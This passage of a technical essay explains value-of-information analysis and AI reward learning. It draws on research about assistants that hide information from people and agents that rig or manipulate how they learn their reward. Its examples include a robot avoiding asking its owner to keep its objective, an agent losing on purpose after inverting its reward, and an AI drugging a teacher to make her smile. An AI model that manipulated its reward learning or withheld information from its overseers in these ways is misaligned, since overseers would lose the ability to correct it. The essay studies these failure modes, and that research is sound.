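| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0 |

The agent needs strong evidence to take the unknown option when the safe option gives a reward of 0.5, and only the strict test can prove that the unknown option is good. If the safe option gives only 0.2, the agent would take the unknown option without a test, so a test helps only if it can prove that the unknown option is poor.

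A modeller who knows something about the decision problem can use a weaker criterion than Blackwell's. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, compare experiments only for decision makers whose preferences are ordered in a certain way. Any ranking that holds for all decision makers also holds for this smaller group, so the restriction keeps all of Blackwell's rankings and may add others.

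Blackwell's comparison also ignores an action's effects other than the information it provides. Taking the unknown option gives more informative feedback than playing safe, but at p = 0.35 the agent should still play safe because the expected loss in the first round outweighs the value of the information.

### Actions that jam feedback

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses Blackwell's comparison to define jamming, which it calls observation interference. In these games, a person and an AI assistant share the same reward function, which only the person knows, and each may see only part of the world. The assistant's action interferes with observation if there is another action that, whatever the person does, would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the person a strictly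 more informative observation.

The same definition of jamming applies to actions that affect an agent's own feedback. Smearing the screen counts as jamming because leaving the screen alone would change only what the agent sees. Choosing the safe option does not count, even though it gives less informative feedback than the unknown option, because the two options give different rewards. Cooking a dinner that fogs the camera does not count unless the robot could have cooked the same dinner without the fog. The definition therefore excludes actions that reduce information in return for something else.

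An agent that obscures its own observations gains nothing unless ignorance is itself beneficial or obscuring them also changes its reward. With two parties, however, Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant sometimes has to interfere with the person's observations to achieve the best result for both of them, even if the person also acts optimally.

For example, suppose a person has just taken the unknown option, and her assistant knows whether the option is good. It can't speak to her, but it can turn off the screen that shows the result. If the screen is always on, her expected reward in the second round is 0.62. If the assistant turns it off exactly when the option is poor, she can take the safe option when the screen is blank and repeat the unknown option when it is on. Her expected reward is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. Each time the assistant turns the screen off, it hides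 the result, but its policy as a whole gives her more information than a screen that is always on.

Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent conflict with the value of information by defining interference for whole policies as well as for single actions. They prove that at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference at the policy level. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning her probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Interference can make her more uncertain without misleading her, so they don't call it deception.

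The person in our example would gain even if she did not understand the signal. A blank screen would give her no new evidence, so she would play safe, which is right when the option is poor. She would expect about 0.64, because the assistant would hide the lucky successes that might have persuaded her to repeat a poor option.

Emmons and colleagues identify two other reasons for an assistant to interfere. First, if the person chooses only for immediate reward, the assistant can sometimes learn more about her preferences from her choices by withholding information. This reason doesn't apply if she acts optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants. Second, if she makes more mistakes when she has complete information, the assistant may hide some of it to make her decision easier. In their experimental model, interfering lets the assistant communicate what it knows but destroys other useful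 information, and the more private information the assistant has, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

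## Checking whether the agent could gain by not observing

So far, no information link has had a negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free observation never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, provided a few other conditions hold. Ramsey had already proved the result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that stayed unpublished during his lifetime. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

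### Good's theorem

The quickest proof compares the agent's policies before and after we add an information link from a variable X to a decision D. The agent can still follow any policy it had before by ignoring X, so the link only adds policies. The best policy in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one.

Good's own proof compares the two terms in Dittmer and Jensen's formula for the value of information. Write E(x, d) for the expected utility of action d when X has the value x. Then

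Σ P(x) · max E(x, d) ≥ max Σ P(x) · E(x, d)

because the left side uses the best action for each x and the right side uses a single action throughout, so the left is at least as large in every term of the sum. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. It does at least as well by choosing the best tax regime for each US state as by imposing one regime on them all.

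By "free", Good means that observing costs no money, time or opportunity. The proof also needs four assumptions:

1. The agent can ignore what it sees.
2. Its utility does not depend on what it knows.
3. Nothing else in the world reacts to its being informed.
4. Its later choices serve the same objective as its present one.

If one of these conditions fails, an agent may do better by not observing, and a modeller who only adds a link will get the wrong value.

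### When the agent cannot ignore what it sees

Suppose the household robot is programmed to do whatever task the owner names at breakfast, and she names the right one only half the time. The robot's expected reward is then 5. If she said nothing, it would cook, with an expected reward of 6. Her answer therefore has a value of −1 to this robot, although it would have a value of 0 to a robot that could ignore her.

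To represent this, the modeller replaces the decision node with a chance node that has an arrow from the answer. The node's function specifies how the robot reacts.

An agent might also be unsure how it will react to what it observes. Good assumes the agent is certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that without this certainty, a rational agent must sometimes reject free and relevant information. Suppose the owner's answer is right 80% of the time, but the robot might mishear it and do the opposite. If the probability of mishearing is r, the robot's expected reward from listening is 8 − 6r. It should refuse to listen if r is above one third, because it then expects less than the 6 it would get without listening.

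Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example, in which the agent reasons correctly but its observations are inexact. A clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can rule out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. Before looking, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Each costs 60 cents, so without looking she buys neither.

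Suppose the hand points to 52. After a glance, she considers 51, 52 and 53 equally likely, so she gives "odd" a probability of two thirds and buys the losing bet. The same thing happens at every position, so looking always costs her 60 cents.

She could avoid the loss if she knew exactly what evidence her glance gave her. Only a hand at 52 leaves positions 51 to 53 open, so she could work out that the position is even. Ahmed and Salow argue that she may not know this, because for all she knows her evidence might equally have been 50 to 52 or 52 to 54. An ordinary information link does not represent this uncertainty. It would let her policy respond differently to each glance, so she would always buy the winning bet and gain 40 cents.

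Some philosophers hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. If they are right, the example fails. The example also depends on how she spreads her probabilities. If she gave the true position 0.8 and each neighbour 0.1, looking would help her. Ahmed and Salow accept that the details are open to dispute, but argue that a principle that depends on how perception works is not the obvious truth it appears to be.

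### When utility depends on knowing

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask whether a rational agent would ever pay to avoid free information. One of their examples is a person about to see a mystery play who would rather not hear who did it.

Suppose the play is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the culprit and 3 if she does, and she could go to a concert worth 6 instead. If she doesn't know the ending, she sees the play and gets 10. If a friend tells her the ending, she goes to the concert and gets 6, so the information leaves her 4 worse off. She could still go to the play, but she would get only 3 because she would know the culprit.

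A link from the culprit's identity to her choice has no value by itself, because she would enjoy the play equally whether the butler or the doctor did it. The diagram also needs a node for whether she knows the ending, with an arrow to her utility. Hearing the ending adds the link and changes this node, and the change to the node causes the whole loss of 4.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* traces the problem to how the proof represents learning. In his version, a person chooses between a crime novel and a biography. If she reads a summary of the novel's plot, she learns who the villain is and also that she now knows this, but Good's proof accounts only for the first.

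A reader of Schwarz's post suggested that reading the novel with suspense and reading it without should count as two different acts. That works, but learning the ending then makes the first act unavailable. The informed person can't follow every policy that the uninformed person could, so the proof still doesn't apply.

### When other people react

An observation can also lose its value because other people know about it. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

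Suppose Ana and Ben drive up to opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 10 and the one who waits gets 4. If both wait, they get 6 each, and if both go, they get 0. When neither can see the other, one equilibrium is for each to go with probability 0.5. Each then gets 5 on average, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

| What Ana sees | Ana's expected payoff |
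|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Ben's choice, without his knowledge | 7 |
| Ben's choice, with his knowledge | 4 |

If Ana secretly sees Ben's choice, she can wait when he goes and go when he waits. If he knows that she will see it, he goes, because she will then have to wait. The observation itself raises her payoff by 2, but his reaction lowers it by 3.

To capture Ben's reaction, the diagram needs a node for whether Ana can see his choice, with an arrow from that node to his choice. Subtracting Ana's payoff when she can't see the choice from her payoff when she can then gives −1, the value of being known to be informed. Adding a link that leaves Ben's strategy unchanged would give only the value of secret information.

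### Newcomb's problem and policy nodes

A predictor can create the same difficulty by anticipating what an informed agent would do. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes a problem that William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

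Suppose she can look inside the opaque box before choosing, at no cost, and the predictor took this offer into account. Whether she should look depends on how she evaluates her acts. Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about, so it treats the contents of the box as settled. According to the lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision*, both theories use the same formula for expected utility, but the states of the world must be probabilistically independent of the acts in evidential theory and causally independent of them in causal theory.

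An evidential decision theorist calculates as follows:

| Plan | Probability that the opaque box is full | Expected dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take the opaque box | 0.99 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 0.01 | 11,000 |
| Look, then take both | 0.01 | 11,000 |
| Look, then take the opaque box whatever is in it | 0.99 | 990,000 |

Once she has looked, she knows what the boxes contain, and taking both gives her 1,000 more whatever she saw. She will then take both even if she follows evidential theory, so she can't count on carrying out the last plan. Looking lowers her expected payoff from 990,000 to 11,000, so she would pay up to 979,000 to avoid it.

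Adding an information link gives a very different answer. Suppose the modeller starts with a person who doesn't look and takes only the opaque box, which is therefore full with probability 0.99. The modeller adds a link from the box's contents to her choice, keeps the probability at 0.99 and solves the problem again. She now takes both boxes and expects 991,000, so the link seems to be worth 1,000. But the probability of 0.99 applies to someone who takes one box, and the predictor would have foreseen that a person who looks will take both.

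Schwarz finds the same mistake in Good's proof, which uses the person's current probabilities to average over what she might see. These weights are wrong if choosing to look would change how likely she is to find the money.

If the modeller tried to fix this by drawing an arrow from her choice to the prediction, the information link would complete a cycle from the choice to the prediction, to the contents and back to the choice.

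Adding a policy node avoids the cycle. It has arrows to the prediction, which determines the contents, and to her act, which also depends on anything she has seen. This diagram gives all four values in the table. Policies that respond to the contents need more detail. For example, if she would take both boxes only when the opaque one is full, any prediction will be wrong, so 99% accuracy is impossible.

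If the policy node is her only decision, she loses nothing by looking, because she can adopt the policy of taking the opaque box whatever she sees. She loses the 979,000 only if she chooses again after looking. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the agent can commit to a policy. If it can't, the comparison should include only policies that it would carry out.

### The causal reply and its own problem cases

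A causal decision theorist answers that the money is already in the box or it isn't. If p is her probability that the box is full, she will take both boxes and expect 1,000,000p + 1,000, whether or not she looks. Looking is worth 0 to her, and she thinks the evidential theorist wastes money to avoid bad news about something that is already settled. The evidential theorist can point out that people who refuse to look and take one box end up much richer on average. The causal theorist replies that they are richer because the predictor left more money for them, and that they too would have gained by taking both boxes.

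The two theorists may be analysing different decisions. If the person adopts her policy before the predictor acts, the policy causes the prediction, and causal theory also recommends a policy of taking only the opaque box. If she starts deliberating after the boxes are filled, a causal influence diagram has no arrow from her decision to the prediction.

Causal decision theory can also recommend not observing. In an example Schwarz calls Rain, a person will take a black box or a white box and may first look out of the window. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if it expected her to look, or $2 in the white box if it expected her not to. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box. Before she decides whether to look, she thinks the two predictions equally likely, so she expects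 $1 from not looking and 50 cents from looking. The evidence that changes her choice is her own act of looking, whatever the weather.

In the Middle Knowledge example, a psychologist has predicted which box a person would take without further evidence, and has put $1 in that box. A friend offers the person a note that is 90% likely to name the box with the money. If she doesn't read the note, she expects to get the dollar, because she will take the box the psychologist predicted. If she reads it, she will follow it, and she expects only 90 cents.

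Good's proof assumes that an uninformed choice is worth as much as the best single act. If the person can't tell which box she is disposed to take, each box alone is worth 50 cents to her by causal theory, yet the choice between them is worth $1. A node for her disposition, with arrows to the money and to her act, represents the connection between the two. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to rescue the theorem by having the states describe what each act would cause, but Schwarz thinks these examples show that the repair fails.

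### When later choices serve a different objective

Suppose a student is deciding in the morning whether to find out if there is a party tonight. She thinks it is as likely as not. Her morning and evening selves value the evening differently:

| | Morning self | Evening self |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in and study | 10 | 5 |
| Go out and find a party | 4 | 8 |
| Go out and find no party | 0 | 0 |

If she doesn't find out whether there is a party, her evening self expects 4 from going out and 5 from studying, so she studies and her morning self gets 10. If she finds out, she will go whenever there is a party, and her morning self expects only 7. So in the morning she should avoid finding out, although her evening self would value the information at 1.5.

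The diagram needs separate utility nodes for the two selves. To value information for the morning self, we replace the evening decision with a chance node that follows the evening self's best policy, then calculate the morning self's utility. The same conflict can give an agent a reason not to learn a new reward function, because it would later choose according to the new function instead of its present one.

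Even an agent whose goals never change can have this conflict if it doesn't maximise expected utility. Ahmed and Salow use the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people's preferences are inconsistent with expected utility. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay these amounts in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
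| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Suppose they can learn whether the number is above 11 before they choose. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D, so anyone who then prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. In at least one of the two problems, then, the information can only lead them towards a choice they now reject, and they might pay not to learn it. It is disputed whether these preferences are rational, and Ahmed and Salow don't take sides.

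Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, find a similar effect for agents that represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a bet costs 4 and pays 10 if a fair coin landed heads, so its expected profit is 1. Before betting, the agent can learn whether the coin matches a hidden coin whose bias is unknown. If the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the hidden coin's unknown probability of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, it equals the hidden coin's probability of tails, which is just as uncertain. An agent that judges bets by their worst-case expected profit will refuse the bet after either answer, so by learning the answer it gives up the expected profit of 1.

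Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, Conditionality, that still holds in these cases. Under it, a rational agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. They count doing the same thing regardless of the answer as one kind of dependence, so the agent keeps all its original options.

An agent can make its action depend on the answer without learning the answer. It could program a computer to bet on heads if it rains and on tails if it doesn't, without ever finding out whether it rained. Similarly, a machine that can read the unmarked clock exactly could place the winning bet for someone who can't. In an influence diagram, applying Conditionality amounts to choosing a whole policy at the start. The person with Allais preferences can then commit to gamble D whatever the answer, and the student can commit to studying.

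### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

In the assistance games of Emmons et al., the person and her assistant want the same thing, so extra information seems unlikely to do harm. Emmons et al. cite Bassan et al. (2003), who found that extra information improves every equilibrium of games in which players share a payoff and each moves once, at the same time. That result does not cover assistance games in which the players act in turn and change what each other sees.

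If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, it never has to hide anything. In one example, an assistant can switch on error logging before it tries to install a program on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which yields a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing and get 0. She does nothing if there is no log, but with a log she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns on logging.

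Hiding information can help when the assistant has private knowledge. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only hide entries from the list. If two versions are available and only one is compatible, hiding the incompatible one raises her chance of picking the right version from 50% to 100%. In every optimal pair of policies for this example, the assistant sometimes hides versions, even though she would see more if it hid nothing.

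Hiding a version removes information, but because the assistant hides exactly the incompatible ones, the person can tell from the shortened list which will work. At the policy level, an assistant interferes only if another policy would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate rewards but give the person strictly more information about the state. Under this definition, an assistant can interfere by doing nothing. For example, if it knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle, the person may miss information that a visible attempt would have given her without changing the world or the immediate rewards.

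To prove that some optimal pair of policies avoids interference at this level, Emmons and colleagues extend the idea that an agent can ignore what it sees. If an optimal policy interferes, they replace it with the more informative policy and have the person add enough randomness to what she now sees to recreate her old observations. She then acts as before, and both players do as well as before. This process might never end, because there could be an infinite sequence of ever more informative policies. The proof therefore picks, from the optimal policies at each step, one that leaves the person with the least uncertainty on average. No policy with the same effects can be more informative, because it would reduce her uncertainty further.

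The assistant also wouldn't need to hide versions if it could tell her what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove this for a free channel that can carry everything the assistant has observed. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

### Hiding information to learn a preference

An assistant may also change what a person sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she has to choose one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose one for another job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics processor or an ordinary processor, and a little about whether an ordinary processor comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. Today both computers have ordinary processors, one from AMD and the other from Intel.

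A correctly chosen brand is worth 1 today, and the right kind of computer will be worth 10 later. If the assistant considers each preference equally likely, it has these options:

| What the person sees | Reward today | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true descriptions | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One computer falsely described as having a graphics processor | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

With the true descriptions, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later. The false description makes her choice reveal that preference, but she then gets her favourite brand only half the time.

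This is also interference at the policy level, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pair can get 10.5 without a false description. They could agree in advance that she picks the left-hand computer if she wants a graphics processor and the right-hand one if she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to learn an arbitrary code and sometimes give up the brand she prefers. If she takes the best computer on offer instead, she is pursuing today's reward rather than the shared total, and the theorem no longer rules out interference.

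The assistant could just ask, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that it would have to ask too often.

The theorem can also fail when the person makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options has a utility either 1 or 7 higher than the other. A short summary shows which option is better, and the full manual also shows by how much. Emmons and colleagues model a person who chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, so she errs more often when the options are close in expected utility.

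After reading the manual, she picks the better option 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1, so her expected value is about 3.86. After reading the summary, she treats the difference as its average of 4 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, which raises her expected value to about 3.93. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. A perfectly rational person would have an expected value of 4 either way, because she could ignore the extra detail.

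The modeller should again use a chance node to describe how such a person reacts to what she reads. The more random her choices are, the more the assistant gains by restricting them. In a simulated choice among five products, Emmons and colleagues find that when the person chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of them, which in effect makes the choice for her.

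## Separating learning about a reward from changing it

In most of the examples so far, the owner knew what she wanted before the robot acted, so asking her could only reveal her wish. But a designer might build a robot that adopts whatever reward function people give it. Its questions can change the reward function as well as reveal it, and the usual subtraction gives only the sum of the two effects. To separate them, we can compare this robot with one that can learn about the reward function but not change it.

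### How much of the gain is information?

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for cooking if its owner wants that, and 4 for washing if she wants that instead. The unwanted task gives 0, and the robot considers the two wishes equally likely. If it acts without knowing her wish, it cooks and expects 5. If she wrote down her wish last night and the robot can read the note first, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the note is worth 2.

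Suppose instead that there is no note, and the robot takes its reward function from the first person it asks. It knows that one member of the household will say "cooking" and another will say "washing". It asks the one who will say "cooking", cooks and gets 10, which is 5 more than it expects from acting without asking. An accurate note would have provided 2 of that 5, so 2 is the value of information, and the other 3 comes from control over the answer.

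The split depends on which part we count first. If we first count the robot's ability to set the reward function, control is worth the full 5, and hearing the answer adds nothing because the robot already knows what it will hear. Counting the note first is more useful to a designer who wants to know how much the robot can gain beyond honest learning. The owner gets no benefit from the extra 3. If she has a wish, a robot that always cooks satisfies it half the time and earns 5 by her standard, compared with 7 for a robot that reads the note.

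Control can also give the robot a reason not to ask. Suppose the owner is the only person it can ask, she is equally likely to give either answer, and its reward function keeps rewarding cooking unless it asks. The robot expects a reward of 10 if it doesn't ask and 7 if it does, so it will give up as much as 3 to avoid asking. Asking can harm the robot here because it can replace the robot's objective, whereas free information can't harm an agent that keeps the same objective.

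A less extreme default can have the same effect. Let d be the weight on cooking in the robot's reward function if it never asks. If d is at least 0.5, the robot cooks when it doesn't ask and expects a reward of 10d, so it avoids asking whenever d is above 0.7. When d is 0.5, the default matches the odds of her answer, and asking is worth 2 again.

### Two causal graphs

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. The agent alternates between actions and observations for a fixed number of steps, and the complete record is its history, h. The environment, μ, determines the probability of each observation given the actions and observations before it. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, over the possible ones. Once the history is complete, a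 learning process, ρ, assigns each reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ). The agent then receives the reward that R assigns to h.

In the first causal graph, arrows run from the agent's policy to its actions, from the actions to the history, and from the history to the reward function, so the reward function is a descendant of the policy. In the second graph, the reward function depends on the environment instead. The agent still uses its history to work out which environment it is in, but no directed path runs from its policy to the reward function. In both graphs, the final reward also depends on the history, because the agent still has to do the task.

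The robot that reads the note fits the second graph, with the owner's wish as part of the environment, but the robot that chooses whom to ask fits only the first graph.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it could have come from the second graph. That requires a rule, η, that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

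P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over environments. The agent can then be unsure of its reward function because it doesn't know the environment, or because the rule itself is random, but its actions have no effect on either.

Unriggable learning is a weaker condition that concerns averages. The average reward function after a complete history is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

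where the sum runs over reward functions. Such an average is itself a reward function. With equal weights on the owner's two possible wishes, for example, cooking gives 5 and washing gives 2. A process is unriggable if, after any partial history k, the sum

Σ P(h | k, π, ξ) · e(h)

over complete histories is the same for every policy π. Whatever the agent does next, it expects to end with the same average reward function.

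Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever an agent does, its current probabilities for the environments equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the same is true of the agent's probabilities for reward functions. The robot whose default is cooking breaks this rule, because its final probability for cooking is 1 if it doesn't ask and averages 0.5 if it does.

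Papers use "uninfluenceable" and "unriggable" differently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) covers people whose preferences change over time. It calls a reward uninfluenceable if, under every policy, the probabilities of how it evolves are the same as if the agent did nothing. A policy could meet that condition and still change which reward function arises in particular cases, as long as the changes cancel out.

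In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that uninfluenceable learning is like a medical treatment that has no effect on any individual, and that unriggable learning is like one that has no effect on average.

### A child who asks a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers the parents would give. Each environment works like a state of a mapping variable, because it specifies what both parents would answer, although the child will ask only one.

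The learning process is the same throughout, but whether the child can manipulate it depends on the prior:

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
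| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the environment determines the right career, and asking either of them reveals it.

If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds of each career, but it determines the career when the parents disagree. Suppose a rule η assigned a career to the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so η must assign banking to it. By the same reasoning, η must also assign medicine to it, because a child who asks the father hears "doctor" and becomes certain of medicine. No rule can do both, so the process is influenceable.

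With the third prior, the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function applies. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from asking the father. Yet asking the father is better under both reward functions. The banker function gives 10 for asking him and 9 for asking her, and the doctor function gives 1 and 0.

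They call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never does it. But for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does. One such relabelling of the child's original problem would lead to this behaviour.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable learning still allows some manipulation. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess. Normally the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, however, it can invert the reward function, so that it still plays the side the coin assigns but gets 1 if the other side wins.

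With or without the inversion, the agent has a 0.5 probability of ending with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose the agent would win half its games if it tried, and no game ends in a draw. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it leaves the reward function alone and 1 if it inverts it and then loses on purpose.

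The definition of unriggable learning compares only the average reward function, which the inversion leaves unchanged. But the inversion does change which reward function the agent has when it plays each side.

### What the partial converse adds

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same probabilities for observations and the same average reward function after every complete history, so the same policies are optimal for both. The counterpart may need a different set of environments, with a different prior and different reward functions.

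*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the result with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child decides which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child hears "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks, just as it does when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. But now the ghost's opinion alone determines the career, so the process is uninfluenceable.

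The chess game also has a counterpart, in which a fixed fact determines which colour ought to win and inverting changes the side the agent plays instead of the reward function. The agent sees each side come up half the time, and every history leads to the same reward function as before. The agent inverts first, which guarantees that it will play the side that ought to lose. Once it sees which side it has, it can infer which colour ought to win, and it deliberately loses even though it cannot change that fact. The converse therefore shows that an unriggable agent behaves as if it were learning about the world, but this may not be the behaviour its designers wanted.

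The counterpart's reward functions can also be odd. Armstrong and colleagues build one for the child using the original four environments. When both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. When the parents disagree, it is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor functions. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell these cases apart, and the average of their reward functions is the banker function.

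*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that unriggable learning is fragile if it isn't also uninfluenceable. Suppose the child believes all four combinations are equally likely, then finds the father's diary and concludes that he has an 80% chance of saying "doctor". Asking him now gives an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, while asking the mother still gives 5.5, so the child can push its career towards banking by asking the mother. If it found the ghost's diary instead, its expectations for both parents would change together, so it would still gain nothing by choosing between them.

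Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a riggable process unriggable by adding an algebraic correction to the reward function after each answer, so that the average no longer depends on what the agent does. For the robot whose reward function stays at cooking unless it asks, the corrected reward function after the answer "washing" is an equal mixture of the two. The robot then expects 5 from cooking and 2 from washing, so it cooks even though the owner has just asked it to wash. The correction removes the robot's reason to avoid her, but it also makes the robot ignore what she says.

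### Learning the wrong thing honestly

An agent can still learn something useless from an uninfluenceable process. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online summary of the paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI could ask a guard at random and believe the answer. This process is uninfluenceable, but the answer will be false half the time.

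A more careful AI might first find out which guard is honest and commit itself to that guard's answer once it is certain. This process is riggable. If the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake" but death would be easier to provide, it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain. It could also force the honest guard to say "death".

A reader of the summary objected that an uninfluenceable process doesn't stop an agent from manipulating people for other reasons. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its reward is how much its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change its reward function, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that make her smile. The reader argued for separating the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment in the causal graph, as Everitt and colleagues do in some of their diagrams. A modeller could then look for paths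 to reward that run through her state of mind.

A small change to the available actions can also make the learning process influenceable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to a private forum if they know the password. Letting the bot ask users for the password keeps the process uninfluenceable. If it can send them any message, it can tell them the password and collect the reward when they repeat it.

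### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the reward function on a counterfactual. Their example is an agent told to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If the agent must maximise whatever function the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own. But writing in the envelope no longer helps if the agent must maximise the function the envelope would have contained had the agent never been turned on.

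To apply this in general, the designer chooses a default policy, π, and defines

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

where the sum runs over complete histories. For each environment, we imagine that the agent had followed the default policy and ask which reward function it would have learned. The answer depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

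The child's default could be to ask the mother. The right career is then whatever she would say, and asking the father helps only if his answer is evidence of hers. The household robot's default could be to ask the owner at breakfast. The robot would then gain nothing by instead asking another member of the household who will say "cooking."

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a 4 × 3 grid. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker reward function, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and if it visits neither, it gives both functions equal weight. An episode ends when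 the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

They trained two agents with Q-learning, running each setup 1,000 times. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. The counterfactual agent adopts the answer the mother would give if the agent went straight to her. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learned. "True value" means the value according to the mother's answer, which the experiment treats as correct.

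| What the agent knows | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its true value | Counterfactual agent | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and does what she says | 5.0 |
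| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | The same | 5.2 |

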